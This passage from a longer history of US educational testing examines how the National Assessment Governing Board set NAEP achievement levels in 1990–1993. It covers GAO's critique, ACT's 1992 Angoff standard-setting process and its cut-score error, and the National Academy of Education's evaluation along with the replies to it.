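- The Board should get NCES to review the technical side of its policies before adopting them, test new procedures on a small scale first, and prescribe the ends of policy but not the technical details.
- For its two testing and measurement seats, the Board should nominate only people trained and experienced in designing and analysing large-scale tests.
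- Congress should say what it had meant by "appropriate achievement goals" and clarify which body was responsible for what.

The first recommendation came late, two months after NCES released the 1992 mathematics results in April 1993. Education Week called that release the first NAEP report to present results primarily against the Board's standards. Withdrawal would have meant changing how NCES presented results that newspapers had already printed.

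### The Board and NCES reply

The Board rejected most of this. In a reply that Vinovskis reprints, it argued that NAEP should report results primarily against challenging standards, because comparing one group of students with another was no longer enough, and that GAO had made no compelling case for going back solely to averages, percentiles and benchmarks. It said that achievement levels were a proper way to report NAEP results and that the 1992 levels would stay. It also said that GAO's report was unbalanced, with many undocumented assertions, and out of date. In the Board's view, the report focused too much on 1990, mostly on the first phase of that work, and neglected the better process used in 1992, for which the Board had given ACT a $1.5 million contract.

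The Board agreed that technical advice was important and said it regularly sought such advice. But it wanted NAEP to be guided by a representative body, not "a closed circle of federal officials and technicians".

NCES agreed with much of GAO's analysis but differed on a few points. It supported a clearer division of labour in the law, with the Board giving broad policy advice and NCES supplying the technical expertise. NCES stood to gain authority from that arrangement, so its support was not entirely disinterested. However, it had told GAO the year before that the 1990 results would probably have failed NCES's own review.

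### What is left of GAO's case

The complaint about dates is a reasonable objection to the procedural findings. The Board took its 1990 cut scores from the later meetings with other judges, so faults in the first panel's work do not show that the adopted numbers had the same faults. The Board had also replaced the 1990 levels, which were a trial, by mid-1993. But it was wrong to say that GAO had not recognised the improvements. GAO wrote that the Board had improved its procedures "substantially" in 1992, and then said that the validity of the interpretation was still unresolved.

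That point still holds, because it does not depend on the choice of judges or their training. In 1992 the Board was still attaching descriptions of particular skills to points on a scale of overall performance. A better panel might choose a more sensible cut score, but Nora and Luis would still have the same total. The Board could have answered GAO by showing that students above each cut score had the skills in the description, but its four points contain no such evidence.

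In *Mapping test items to the 1992 NAEP mathematics*, Sugrue, Novak and colleagues (1995) examined whether the 1992 descriptions were clear, whether the questions covered the skills in them and whether students could do what the descriptions said. They found it "not appropriate to conclude" that students at a given level knew and could do what its description indicated. The team was not new to the dispute, since it included Linn and Koretz, who had criticised the 1990 levels, but it studied the 1992 levels, which the Board said GAO had neglected. The researchers recommended that the Board start again and develop the levels together with new frameworks and questions, which was close to GAO's view that measuring content needed new tests.

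In 1993 the Board removed predictions about readiness for later life and study from its definitions, so most of the complaint about them no longer applied.

GAO's call for withdrawal is harder to judge. The Board could reasonably regard the vagueness of average scores as a serious defect. But GAO had asked for conventional reporting only until an alternative proved sound, so the Board was partly arguing against a permanent return that nobody had proposed. In the meantime, GAO preferred average scores, even though they were hard to interpret, because people could easily misinterpret the achievement levels.

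Hiring ACT addressed the charge that the Board had too few technical resources, but not the worry that it might fail to see when a policy raised a technical question. The Board did more about this than its reply suggests. According to GAO, it set up a formal procedure for NCES to review its policies, tested the 1992 and 1994 procedures in advance and appointed suitably qualified people. GAO's list marks every recommendation as "Closed – Implemented", but that label is unreliable, because it also appears beside the recommendation to withdraw the instruction on the 1992 results, on which GAO commented, "NAGB has not followed this recommendation." GAO added that changes in methods and reporting were meant to guard against misleading interpretations.

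### A phrase that GAO did not use

Education Week reported on 14 July 1993 that GAO had found the Board's approach "fundamentally flawed". Mark Musick, who by then chaired the Board, wrote to the editor that the report never said so. GAO's published summary, findings and recommendations don't use that phrase, but GAO did call the 1990 approach "procedurally flawed" and the Board's interpretations "of doubtful validity".

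Musick also wrote that GAO's central criticism was "actually quite limited", because it concerned reporting and interpretation, not whether the Board could set standards on NAEP or the basic process for setting them. He was right that GAO thought some kind of standard was possible, but the auditors did criticise the process. They wrote of "conceptual and technical flaws inherent in" the Board's approach, called it unsuited to NAEP and asked the Board to stop using it. Musick's reading is also hard to reconcile with the Board's formal reply, which rejected the argument that trying to set standards on NAEP was "conceptually flawed". GAO had made that criticism of the Board's approach, not of standards in general.

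The phrase "fundamentally flawed" comes from two later evaluations, not from GAO's. The National Academy of Education's panel applied it to the Angoff method in September 1993, and NCES quotes a National Academy of Sciences panel that applied it in 1998 to the procedures then in use. The National Academy of Education argued that judges could not do what the method required, whereas GAO's main objection would hold even if they did it perfectly. In 2011, Education Week distinguished between the two 1993 verdicts and attributed only "procedurally flawed" to GAO.

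## 1992: the second attempt, step by step

In September 1991, weeks after the evaluators submitted their final report, the Board hired American College Testing (ACT) to set new levels in mathematics, reading and writing. ACT ran a widely used college-admissions test and had set passing scores for many licensing exams. *NAEP Board Mulls New Standards for Math Performance* (Education Week, 1992) reports that Truby put the budget at $1.3 million, slightly less than the figure the Board later gave GAO.

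In May 1992, before it had the new levels, the Board resolved unanimously to make them "the initial and primary means" of reporting every 1992 NAEP test. It had only draft descriptions from ACT at the time. Reporting the results in the traditional way as well would have cost another $500,000, which members did not think was justified. GAO had called this plan premature two months earlier.

### Finding the judges

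The Board wanted teachers to make up 55 percent of the judges, other educators 15 percent and the general public 30 percent. Bourque paraphrases one member's view that setting standards was too important to leave to educators alone, since employers and others also had a stake in it. The plan was for six panels, one for each grade in mathematics and in reading. Each would have 20 judges (11 teachers, three other educators and six members of the public) and two reserves.

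There was no national list of suitable judges to sample at random, so ACT sampled school districts instead. For each subject, it drew 40 districts to find teachers, 40 to find other educators and 80 to find members of the public. It balanced the districts by region, wealth and enrolment, and added 15 private schools. It then identified people connected with those districts who could nominate judges, including some outsiders such as university deans and state education officers. According to the National Academies, there were 424 nominators for mathematics and 353 for reading, and each could name up to four people per grade.

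A teacher needed at least five years' experience, including two in the subject and grade, and a nominator who considered them "outstanding". Members of the public had to be familiar with the subject at that grade but could not be current or former educators. Nominators outside teaching could propose themselves.

The selection was random only up to the choice of districts. ACT sent its list of nominators to the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics and the International Reading Association, which could lobby the nominators for particular candidates, and ACT and the Board made the final selection. Members of the public who know eighth-grade mathematics and will spend several days discussing it are also not typical. Still, the panels were much more mixed than the 1990 meetings whose results the Board had used, where more than 70 percent of the judges were classroom teachers. In 1992 teachers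 made up 53 percent of the mathematics judges and 56 percent of the reading judges, and members of the public made up just over a quarter in each subject.

Mathematics had 68 judges, 22 to 24 per grade. Thomas Saterfiel, a vice president of ACT, told Education Week that getting the error as low as possible would take 108 per grade, but he doubted that this was worth four times the money. His doubt was reasonable, because the random error in a panel's average shrinks with the square root of the number of judges. Going from 23 judges to 108 cuts the error by only a little more than half. If individual judges' cut scores typically lie 16 points from the average, the error falls from about 3.3 points to 1.5.

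### A rehearsal, then the descriptions

ACT tried out the whole procedure in St. Louis in February 1992, with judges nominated from local school districts. It used the reading test because that test had every type of question found in the other subjects. The judges needed more time to agree on what each level meant before they could comfortably rate questions, so ACT lengthened that part. It also changed the format and order of the feedback. The mathematics panels met in the same city for four days in March.

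This time the judges described the students before rating the questions. They started from the Board's general definitions, some sample questions and a presentation on the framework, the document that sets out what a NAEP test covers. ACT told them to judge by the framework rather than by their own idea of mathematics or reading as a whole. The judges also took a version of the test and marked their own answers, partly to remind them what it was like to work against the clock.

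Each grade's judges then split into four groups of five or six, and each group listed what students at each level should be able to do. ACT combined the lists, and every judge picked the five or six statements that best described each level. The statements a majority chose formed a shorter list of six to ten per level. The judges removed anything that did not fit the framework, added points they thought were missing and discussed the wording. ACT's subject specialists edited the result for consistency between levels and grades, and the judges then reached general agreement on the final text.

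Some of the draft mathematics descriptions could help a judge much more than others. At grade 12, Advanced students were to show mastery of topics including trigonometric and exponential functions, which a judge can look for in a question. At grade 4, Basic students were to show "some evidence" of understanding, while Proficient students would "consistently" integrate that understanding in solving problems and Advanced students would do so fully. Two judges could agree on the grade 4 wording and still picture students with quite different abilities.

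### Three rounds of rating

ACT trained all the judges together in sessions of one to two hours so that everyone heard the same instructions, and facilitators then reviewed the material with the judges for each grade. The training included about two hours on the rating method and a practice session with real questions. The trainers presented the levels as cumulative, so a Proficient student was supposed to have the Basic skills too. GAO later questioned this assumption.

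ACT divided the questions into two halves, balanced for difficulty and question type, and half of each panel rated each one. For each multiple-choice or short-answer question, a judge imagined 100 students on the borderline of each level and estimated how many would answer correctly. With 100 questions and three levels, that came to 300 ratings, and the judges went through the same questions three times.

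Before the first round, they answered the questions themselves and checked their answers against the scoring guides. They then rated the questions without knowing how anyone else had rated them or how students had done.

Before the second round, each judge saw how his or her average rating compared with the group's and with every other judge's. The group discussed why some averages were extreme, including the possibility that a judge had misunderstood the task. The judges also saw how students had actually performed on each question, which ACT called a reality check. This could expose some obvious mistakes. For example, a judge might have estimated that 80 of 100 fourth-graders on the Basic borderline would answer a mathematics question correctly, when only 40 percent of all fourth-graders had. Most fourth-graders reached Basic, so a student on that borderline is weaker than average, and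 80 is almost certainly too high. The figures were less help with the Advanced borderline, because it is hard to infer how the strongest few students performed from an average for all students.

Before the third round, ACT gave each judge feedback on their consistency, marking the questions they had rated differently from other questions of similar difficulty. The invented Judge A, whose first and last ratings implied borderline students 19 points apart, could have learned of the gap this way. Judges could discuss doubtful questions in small groups, but ACT advised them to change a rating only if a fresh look at the whole question justified it.

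The 1992 ratings had a milder form of the ambiguity that "ought" created in the 1990 ratings. ACT asked judges how borderline students *would* perform, but the judges had to picture those students from descriptions of what they *should* be able to do.

### Student papers for the long questions

Extended-response questions needed a different method because an answer could earn a 1, 2, 3 or 4, so judges could not simply estimate how many students would get it right. ACT used what it called the boundary exemplars method. Judges read actual student answers, 20 to 25 in mathematics and 24 in reading, and chose three papers to represent borderline work at Basic, Proficient and Advanced.

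This spared the judges from predicting an imaginary student's answers, but the method was cruder because there were only a few possible scores. A judge who thought borderline Proficient work fell between a 2 and a 3 had to choose a paper with one or the other. Mathematics also had far fewer of these questions than right-or-wrong ones, so each choice of paper counted for more.

Both kinds of judgment had to end up as one cut score. The scores of the chosen papers can be placed on NAEP's scale with curves fitted to student data, much as the probabilities can. ACT then combined the two results by information weighting. "Information" here is a statistical measure of how sharply a question distinguishes students just below a given score from those just above it, and questions with more of it get more weight. Suppose the right-or-wrong questions put a cut score at 250 and the long ones put it at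 280, with weights of 80 and 20 percent:

0.8 × 250 + 0.2 × 280 = 256

If the long questions were mistakenly given 30 percent of the weight, the cut score would be 259. The gap between the two question types was wide in the real exercise too, and it became one of the main pieces of evidence in the next evaluation. It also made the result unusually sensitive to errors in the weights, such as the one ACT had made.

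### The cut scores and the error

The ratings changed little between rounds. Most of the mathematics cut scores shifted by a few points, with the largest change in the grade 4 Advanced cut, which fell from 292.9 to 283.4. In reading, the grade 4 Advanced cut fell from 287.5 to 273.4.

The table gives the mathematics panels' averages after the third round and the share of students at or above each level in the 1992 results, both from the National Academies' *Reliability of the Achievement Levels* (2017). The last column shows the cut scores NAEP used after correcting ACT's error in 1996.

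| Mathematics | Panel average, round 3 | Students at or above, 1992 | Cut score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 Basic | 212.8 | 61% | 214 |
| Grade 4 Proficient | 251.1 | 18% | 249 |
| Grade 4 Advanced | 283.4 | 2% | 282 |
| Grade 8 Basic | 256.4 | 63% | 262 |
| Grade 8 Proficient | 300.7 | 25% | 299 |
| Grade 8 Advanced | 337.1 | 4% | 333 |
| Grade 12 Basic | 292.4 | 64% | 288 |
| Grade 12 Proficient | 335.0 | 16% | 336 |
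| Grade 12 Advanced | 365.9 | 2% | 367 |

The percentages predate the correction, so they do not correspond to the last column. In reading, 59 percent of fourth-graders, 69 percent of eighth-graders and 75 percent of twelfth-graders reached Basic or above. In the same grade order, 25, 28 and 37 percent reached Proficient or above, and no more than 5 percent in any grade reached Advanced. The corrected reading cut scores for Basic, Proficient and Advanced are 208, 238 and 268 at grade 4, 243, 281 and 323 at grade 8, and 265, 302 and 346 at grade 12.

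Bourque wrote in an appendix published with the National Assessment of Educational Progress' *Participants in the Objectives and Item Development Process* that the 1990 and 1992 exercises had "produced remarkably similar results". The 1992 procedure was far better, but it had not changed the numbers much. The Board could take this as a sign that its levels were stable, but both exercises used the Angoff method, so any bias built into it would have affected both.

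ACT admitted its mistake in a letter to the Department of Education in the autumn of 1995. Education Week reported that ACT's software had given too much weight to questions with written answers in both subjects. ETS had found the problem while reviewing its own scoring error, which Lawton (1995) had covered shortly before in *Computer 'Glitch' Forces Recalculation of NAEP Scores*. ETS's program had treated some skipped written questions as missing instead of wrong, and correcting this typically moved a grade's average score by one point. Officials said these were the first errors that had forced them to correct published NAEP results. They described ACT's error as fairly slight and said it would not affect trends or the ranking of states. The National Center for Education Statistics' *The Setting of Achievement Levels* records that both subjects were corrected in 1996.

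The error does not fully explain why the final cut scores differ from the panels' averages. The 1995 report said that fixing it would lower the cut scores, and the fourth-grade Advanced cut in reading is about five points below the panel's figure. But the eighth-grade Basic cut in mathematics is more than five points above the panel's. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, the Board set the mathematics levels in September 1992. The Board was free to depart from the panels' averages, and ETS's rescoring affected the scale.

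Although ACT had advisers inside and outside the company checking its technical decisions, the error went unnoticed for three years, until a review of the computer programs found it. A wrong average score can conflict with other evidence about students, but a cut score has no true value to compare it with, so one that is five points off looks as plausible as the intended one.

### What the judges thought of it

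ACT surveyed the judges after each round and again at the end. Of the 68 mathematics judges, 56 percent said they would definitely be willing to sign a statement recommending the levels, and 43 percent, all but one of the rest, said they probably would. In reading, 65 percent would definitely sign and 28 percent probably would. Large majorities in both subjects found the instructions clear and thought the levels would be defensible. They were a little more guarded about their own ratings. Only 28 percent of the mathematics judges and 17 percent of the reading judges were totally confident in them.

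In the same survey, 18 percent of mathematics judges and 35 percent of reading judges said they had felt coerced, at least to some extent, into changing their ratings in the second round. Only about 3 percent in mathematics and 8 percent in reading felt this strongly. According to ACT's records, nobody tried to make judges change their ratings, and there is no reason to doubt this. But a judge who learns that his or her average is the highest in the room, and then hears the group discuss why, may feel some pressure anyway. Agreement among judges counts as evidence that a cut score is reliable, but it is weaker evidence if they reached it under pressure.

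ACT concluded that the judges "generally reported that 'it worked'". The National Academies point out that people who have just spent days on a joint task become invested in its result. Saterfiel also said in May that ACT had not yet analysed all the student data it needed to turn the ratings into achievement levels, so the mathematics judges had endorsed the levels in March before anyone knew exactly where they would fall on the scale. The judges' answers are good evidence about the instructions, schedule and conduct of the meeting, but poor evidence about whether students above the cut scores had the skills in the descriptions. Saterfiel acknowledged that the Board had not yet studied the levels' validity.

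### Practices that lasted

Several features of the exercise were unusual in 1992 and have since become routine. Earlier panels had discussed what a barely competent candidate was like, but the National Academies describe NAEP's as the first to work from formal written descriptions. Most US states now use such descriptions when they set standards on their own tests, and some researchers have found that judges' ratings vary less with them. Choosing a separate method for each type of question was also new, and specialists now recommend it. Bourque adds that systematic feedback between rounds was still fairly new, and that ACT refined it with each new subject.

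In 1992 the judges wrote their descriptions for a test that already existed, so its questions could not have been designed to measure the skills in those descriptions. Starting in 1994, the panels that planned a new NAEP test also drafted preliminary descriptions, which question writers could use as a guide.

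## 1993: the National Academy of Education's evidence and the replies to it

The 1988 law called for an independent evaluation of NAEP's first state-by-state tests, and NCES commissioned a panel of the National Academy of Education to do it. According to Vinovskis, NCES asked the panel to evaluate the achievement levels as well when criticism of them mounted. *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement* (Shepard, Glaser and colleagues, 1993) presented the panel's findings that September, three months after GAO's final report.

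Robert Glaser and Robert Linn chaired the panel, and Lorrie Shepard led its research. Linn had helped write the 1991 critique of the first levels. The panel had far better evidence than the earlier critics. ACT shared all its data from the 1992 meetings. The panel also drew on ten background studies and ran four field studies, each with more than 1,000 students in grades 4 and 8.

### Different questions, different cut scores

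A judge who keeps one borderline student in mind should arrive at about the same cut score from any set of questions, because the conversion to NAEP's scale adjusts for how difficult the questions are. The panel tested this by calculating separate cut scores from different kinds of questions.

In fourth-grade mathematics, the Basic cut score was 210.4 based on the right-or-wrong questions alone, and 61 percent of students reached it. Based on the extended-response questions alone, it was 266.5, and 6 percent reached it. The higher score is ten points above the Basic cut score the eighth-grade judges set for students four years older. The table gives more of the panel's mathematics figures, which the National Academies reprint, with the share of students at or above each cut score in brackets. The last two columns split the right-or-wrong questions into two types.

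| Mathematics | Right-or-wrong | Extended-response | Multiple-choice only | Short-answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 Basic | 210.4 (61%) | 266.5 (6%) | 190.8 (80%) | 218.3 (52%) |
| Grade 4 Proficient | 250.0 (16%) | 304.4 (0.2%) | 246.7 (19%) | 246.9 (19%) |
| Grade 8 Basic | 255.6 (63%) | 302.7 (17%) | 246.3 (71%) | 257.4 (61%) |
| Grade 8 Proficient | 297.5 (21%) | 345.5 (1%) | 294.6 (24%) | 296.1 (23%) |
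| Grade 12 Basic | 288.9 (61%) | 344.3 (9%) | 278.1 (72%) | 307.3 (41%) |
| Grade 12 Proficient | 333.9 (16%) | 374.0 (1%) | 324.3 (24%) | 343.6 (9%) |

(The figures do not combine neatly. In grade 4, both types of right-or-wrong question put Proficient near 247, but together they put it at 250, so the evaluators must have calculated the two comparisons on somewhat different bases.)

The gaps were wider in reading. At grade 12, 48 percent of students reached Proficient using the cut score based on right-or-wrong questions, and 1 percent did using the one based on extended-response questions. Across the three levels and three grades, the extended-response cut scores averaged about 46 points higher in mathematics and 75 points higher in reading. The panel estimated that the largest inconsistencies were equivalent to four to eight grade levels.

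Some of this could be due to the method, since the judges used the Angoff method for right-or-wrong questions but picked out student papers for extended-response ones. They rated both multiple-choice and short-answer questions by the Angoff method, so comparing those two columns helps separate the effect of question type from that of the method. The short-answer cut scores were higher than the multiple-choice ones by an average of 11 points in mathematics and 23 in reading. In fourth-grade mathematics, the gap was 27 points for Basic and practically zero for Proficient, while for Advanced the short-answer cut score was 7 points lower. In reading, the short-answer cut score was always higher, by 8 to 55 points.

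The type of question therefore made a difference on its own, but most of the gap appeared only where the method changed too. Even so, the method may not have caused most of the gap, because writing out an extended solution differs more from multiple choice than giving a short answer does, and judges may expect more of it. To find out, ACT would have needed judges to apply both methods to the same questions, which its design did not include.

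ACT had noticed the problem, and its advisers and the Board's advisers had discussed it many times. The judges might have seen an unrepresentative sample of papers, or had too little training in one of the methods. The long questions might also have measured a somewhat different part of the subject. ACT's technical report said "no definitive conclusion can be reached", and the National Academies found in 2017 that this was still true.

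The panel advised the Board not to report results by level until researchers could explain the difference. The Board instead used a weighted average of the cut scores from the different kinds of question. The fourth-grade Basic cut score in mathematics is about 213 if extended-response questions have 5 percent of the weight and about 222 if they have 20 percent. Roughly ten percentage points fewer students reach the higher score. The same judgments could therefore have led to a higher standard if the test had included more extended-response questions.

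### Easy and hard questions

The cut scores also varied with the difficulty of the questions they were based on. In fourth-grade mathematics, the cut score for Basic was 187.4 based on the easy questions, which 82 percent of students reached, and 205.8 based on the difficult ones, which 66 percent reached. In twelfth-grade mathematics, 42 percent of students were Proficient using the cut score from the easy questions, and 12 percent using the one from the difficult questions. The difficult questions gave the higher cut score in all 18 comparisons across the two subjects.

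This pattern seems to show that judges did not adjust enough for difficulty, though the National Academies describe it as what the Angoff method produces when judges take difficulty into account. The invented Judge A, whose first and last ratings implied borderline students 19 points apart, made this mistake. A student at that panel's cut score of 290 has a 92 percent chance of answering the easiest question correctly and an 18 percent chance on the hardest. Judge A saw that the hardest question was much harder than the easiest but estimated the chances at 90 and 30 percent.

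Such errors partly cancel on a test with a good mix of easy and hard questions, but less so for the lowest and highest levels. Most questions are hard for a borderline Basic student, so a judge who pulls every estimate towards the middle will expect too many correct answers and set Basic too high. If most questions are easy for a borderline Advanced student, the same habit will set Advanced too low. The effect of difficulty is a reason to distrust the cut scores, but it doesn't show that all of them were too high.

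### How far apart the judges were

After the third round of ratings, the standard deviation of the judges' individual cut scores (roughly, their typical distance from the average) was between 12.7 and 18.5 points in mathematics and between 7.3 and 17.1 in reading. The standard deviation of students' scores was about 40. The panel explained that if the judges' standard deviation is 14, the middle two-thirds of their cut scores span 28 points, about the difference between students at the 25th and 50th percentiles.

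The judges disagreed most about the cut score for fourth-grade Basic in mathematics. A judge one standard deviation below the average would have set it at about 194, and a judge one standard deviation above at 231. Based on the percentages the panel published for nearby scores, roughly 77 percent of students would have reached Basic with the lower cut score and 37 percent with the higher one.

Shepard told Education Week that the judges' views varied nearly as much as students' results on the entire test (Viadero, 1993, *Yet Another Report Assails NAEP Assessment Methods*). If she was comparing standard deviations, she exaggerated, since the judges' spread in mathematics was between a third and a half of the students'.

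Discussion between rounds brought the judges closer together in most cases, though usually not by much. In reading, they moved further apart between the first and third rounds on four of the nine cut scores, including all three at grade 8.

But the Board used the average of more than 20 judges' cut scores, which is much steadier than any one judge's. Half of each panel had rated each half of the questions, so ACT could compare the two halves' results to estimate a standard error, a measure of how much the average would vary if ACT repeated the exercise. For fourth-grade Basic in mathematics, the standard error was 1.87 points. The National Academies calculated that 95 percent of repetitions would have put that cut score between 207 and 215. The widest range was for fourth-grade Advanced in reading, from 257 to 293. On average, the standard errors were only 8 or 9 percent of the standard deviation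 of students' scores.

Those figures are respectable, although two groups are very few for this kind of estimate. The two halves also had the same training and followed the same procedure on similar questions. If all the judges tended to expect too much of students who had to write out their answers, both halves would have made the same mistake and still agreed.

### Rewritten descriptions, unchanged ratings

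The judges had rated the questions using descriptions of Basic, Proficient and Advanced students. Other people then rewrote the descriptions, but nobody rated the questions again. If editors change "can add whole numbers" to "can solve problems with whole numbers" and leave the cut score unchanged, the published claim becomes stronger, although no judge has said that a student at that score can solve such problems.

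The National Academies' *Validity of the Achievement Levels* (2017) traces how the mathematics descriptions changed. ACT brought together ten of the original judges and eight new people nominated by mathematics and mathematics-teaching organizations. Some members of the group called the descriptions "inappropriate", "not useful" and "indefensible", and the staff dropped the planned schedule so the group could discuss them. The group agreed to make the wording clearer and more consistent without changing the skills and knowledge each level required. When ACT sent the new text to all the original judges, 88 percent of the responses were positive or mostly positive.

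Three members of the group thought that none of the released questions properly illustrated Advanced work at grade 12. They looked through all the 1992 questions and found none of the type they wanted. The test could therefore offer little direct evidence that Advanced students had some of the skills the three members considered typical of that level.

For the Academy's panel, Edward Silver and Patricia Ann Kenney had 14 mathematics educators who had no part in the earlier work sort the questions by the revised descriptions. Silver and Kenney used the results to calculate a range of plausible scores for each cut. The official cut score fell outside the range in all but one comparison, sometimes above it and sometimes below. They judged that the original descriptions were closer to the 1992 framework and questions, while the revised descriptions were closer to current thinking about what students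 should aspire to in mathematics. If so, the editors had changed what the levels demanded, despite their own rule. The 14 educators also found gaps and inconsistencies within and between grades.

The Board then revised the mathematics descriptions again and lowered the mathematics cut scores by one standard error, but it left the reading cut scores unchanged. When the National Academies asked why it had treated the subjects differently, the Board sent excerpts from its 1992 minutes, which the committee did not think captured the full discussion. Both the descriptions and the cut scores had now changed without any new ratings.

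ACT had 11 people, six of them original judges, sort the questions into achievement levels using the final wording of the Board's descriptions. They agreed on the level of about 60 percent of the questions. Students at each level correctly answered an average of about 65 percent of the questions for that level. ACT concluded that the descriptions were reasonably clear and matched the cut scores.

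Sugrue and colleagues reached a different conclusion by examining each skill in the descriptions separately. They asked mathematics educators to identify the questions that called for each skill, without telling them which level the skill came from. For some skills, more than half of the students at the level whose description included the skill got the typical question wrong. Results varied most at Basic. In many cases, students also did as well on questions for a higher level as on those for their own. These findings are compatible with ACT's, because students can average 65 percent even if most of them lack particular skills. Descriptions that list individual skills need to be checked skill by skill, and the mathematics descriptions did not pass that check.

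The mismatch was probably less serious in reading. The Academy's panel wrote that specialists had found the first descriptions inadequate in both subjects, but according to the National Academies, the first group to review the reading text suggested very few changes. David Pearson and Lizanne DeStefano, who studied the reading levels for the panel, reported a concern that original judges in that group had protected their own work. The panel also complained that the reading judges were unfamiliar with the framework ACT had told them to work from, and relied on their own experience and opinions instead.

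### What teachers and other tests showed

In another of the panel's studies, teachers in grades 4 and 8 compared the descriptions with their own students' classwork and assigned each student to a level. The study used the contrasting-groups method, which generally looks for the test score that best separates the students teachers place at a level from those they place below it. The method doesn't require anyone to imagine a borderline student or guess how one would answer a question.

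The panel also compared the levels with Advanced Placement (AP) examinations, which high-school students take for college credit, the SAT college-admissions test, Kentucky's state assessment and tests administered by the panel's own researchers. According to Viadero, more students were at the three levels than on NAEP in every comparison except Kentucky's, where the proportions were similar. Another study compared NAEP with an international mathematics test for 13-year-olds.

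The teachers' ratings deserve some weight because teachers see months of a student's work, while NAEP collects about an hour of it, and because the teachers were applying the Board's own words. But teachers also tend to compare students with their classmates, so the best student in a weak class may look Proficient. And where a description requires "some evidence" of understanding, each teacher has to decide how much is enough. The study is good evidence that NAEP's labels did not match how informed readers would apply the descriptions, but it can't establish that the teachers' cut scores were better.

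The AP comparison depends heavily on which AP score is matched to Advanced. AP scores run from 1 to 5, and many colleges give credit for a 3. The National Academies repeated the analysis for grade 12 reading with results from 1992 to 2013. The share of all high-school graduates who scored at least 3 in AP English was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than the share at Advanced on NAEP. The difference was only 1 or 2 points for AP scores of at least 4. Students who take an AP exam have usually just finished the course and want the credit, whereas twelfth-graders have little reason to try hard on NAEP.

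### "Fundamentally flawed" and "unreasonably high"

The panel drew two main conclusions. The first was that judges could not maintain a consistent view of what a borderline student should be able to do, and that the Angoff method was therefore "fundamentally flawed for the setting of achievement levels". The second was that the weight of evidence suggested the 1992 levels were "set unreasonably high". The first rests on the judges' ratings and the second mainly on the comparisons with teachers and other tests, so one could be right and the other wrong.

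In the short term, the panel wanted the Board to stop using the Angoff method and to stop reporting results by level as it had in 1992. It wanted any levels for 1994 to be published as drafts, separately from the official NAEP reports. Meanwhile, NAEP could measure progress against percentiles from 1990 and 1992. If a quarter of students had scored above some point in 1992, later reports could give the share scoring above that same point. This would preserve a trend line without anyone having to decide what counts as Proficient. The panel also suggested using international comparisons as benchmarks, creating separate reporting scales within each grade, and inviting subject experts and business leaders to comment on what the results meant. It proposed working with the National Education Goals Panel on how to measure progress over the decade.

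For the long term, the Academy's panel recommended developing the test content and the performance standards together, going back and forth between them over several years, with a standing panel involved for each subject. The Board would evaluate new levels with actual data before using them. The Academy's panel supported having demanding national standards and thought a defensible procedure was "well within reach", but it wrote that standards "cannot be set in 3 days nor in 3 months".

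Mark Musick, the Board's chairman, told Viadero that the Board was not "handcuffed" to its methods but did not believe that the criticisms "swamp the boat". He said setting standards was a matter of policy and informed judgment, not "a scientific search for 'truth.'" He and other defenders pointed out that the Angoff method was commonly used and accused the panel of ignoring favourable data, such as the Kentucky results.

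NCES accepted the idea of achievement levels but was uneasy about how the Board had set them. Many of its staff would have preferred to keep the levels out of NCES reports, but the Board wanted the visibility and legitimacy those reports would bring. In the 1992 reading report, the two bodies compromised by putting the levels after the ordinary scale scores, with a warning that procedures might change. The report also included a separate analysis of what students at each level had shown they could do, and a footnote citing four evaluations of the levels, all critical.

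### ACT's 83 percent

ACT had its own evidence that the judges had understood the mathematics questions. It first sorted 619 questions by the judges' average ratings, counting a question once for each grade in which it appeared. A question went into Basic if the judges thought a borderline Basic student had more than a 65 percent chance of answering it correctly. Of the remaining questions, those that they thought a borderline Proficient student had the same chance of answering correctly went into Proficient, and the rest went into Advanced. ACT then used student data to estimate the actual chance that a student exactly at each cut score would answer correctly, and counted a match if it was at least 65 percent.

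There were 514 matches, or 83 percent. The match rate was 97 percent for Basic questions, 87 percent for Proficient and 72 percent for Advanced. The judges' ratings also correlated well with students' chances of success, with coefficients between 0.78 and 0.93. ACT concluded that the cut scores were consistent with the descriptions of the levels.

The correlations show that the judges could tell easier questions from harder ones, which counts in their favour. The 83 percent is weaker evidence, because the cut scores came from those same ratings and a fair amount of agreement was likely. The check was also one-sided. If judges gave a borderline Basic student a 70 percent chance on an easy question and the true figure was 95 percent, it counted as a match, even though errors of that kind make easy questions yield low cut scores. Students' chances on the Advanced questions fell short of 65 percent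 in more than a quarter of cases. Because ACT used the judges' average ratings, its check did not measure how far they disagreed with each other.

### Kane and Cizek

The Board commissioned several papers in reply to the panel, including one by Michael Kane, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, who thought the evidence was far too weak for such strong conclusions. The panel had called the Angoff method fundamentally flawed because judges' ratings varied between questions and three rounds did not bring consensus. Kane wrote that this attacked a "straw man", based on unreasonable assumptions about what the method was designed to do. The method works with totals and averages, so it can tolerate many poor ratings of single questions if the errors are not all in the same direction. It also doesn't require judges to agree, and the Board's side had said in 1991 that a spread of opinions was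 natural.

Kane also found the comparisons with other measures "a mixed bag". The international data suggested to him that the cut scores might be too low, and the Kentucky results that they were about right. The AP results suggested that Advanced at grade 12 might be too high, and the SAT comparison was ambiguous because nobody had a clear criterion for an advanced SAT score. He thought the claim that the cut scores were "unreasonably high" depended mainly on the contrasting-groups study with teachers, which he said had serious problems.

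This is a fair criticism of how confident the panel was, but Kane's tally combines evidence on different questions. If many students abroad would reach Proficient, the level is attainable, which matters to a board deciding how ambitious to be. But that doesn't show whether American students just below the cut score lack the skills in the description, which is what the teacher study examined. Students can fall short of a level that is modest by international standards and still have the skills it describes. The panel also blurred this distinction with the phrase "unreasonably high".

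Gregory Cizek, then an assistant professor at the University of Toledo, broadly agreed with Kane and added five criticisms. He said the panel had relied on researchers without expertise in standard setting, had not applied accepted guidelines for evaluation, had based its conclusions on studies poorly suited to its questions, and had presented those conclusions in a systematically unbalanced way. He also said its recommendations would substantially harm NAEP's credibility and validity.

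The complaint about expertise fits some of the subject specialists who wrote background studies better than it fits the panel's leaders, since Linn co-directed a national research centre on standards and testing. The complaint about the studies is stronger, because the comparison of question types, one of the panel's most striking pieces of evidence, could not separate the effects of the questions from those of the method. On credibility, the panel had predicted the opposite, that flawed levels might damage NAEP, but neither prediction bears on whether the levels were sound. Cizek himself said the report had identified issues in the setting of the levels and in NAEP's questions and scaling that needed further investigation.

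Vinovskis notes that the Academy was prestigious and its report circulated widely, while the papers by Kane and Cizek received very little attention. Many policymakers knew that the panel had called the process fundamentally flawed, but most probably did not know that specialists had disputed that judgment.

### Is the method at fault?

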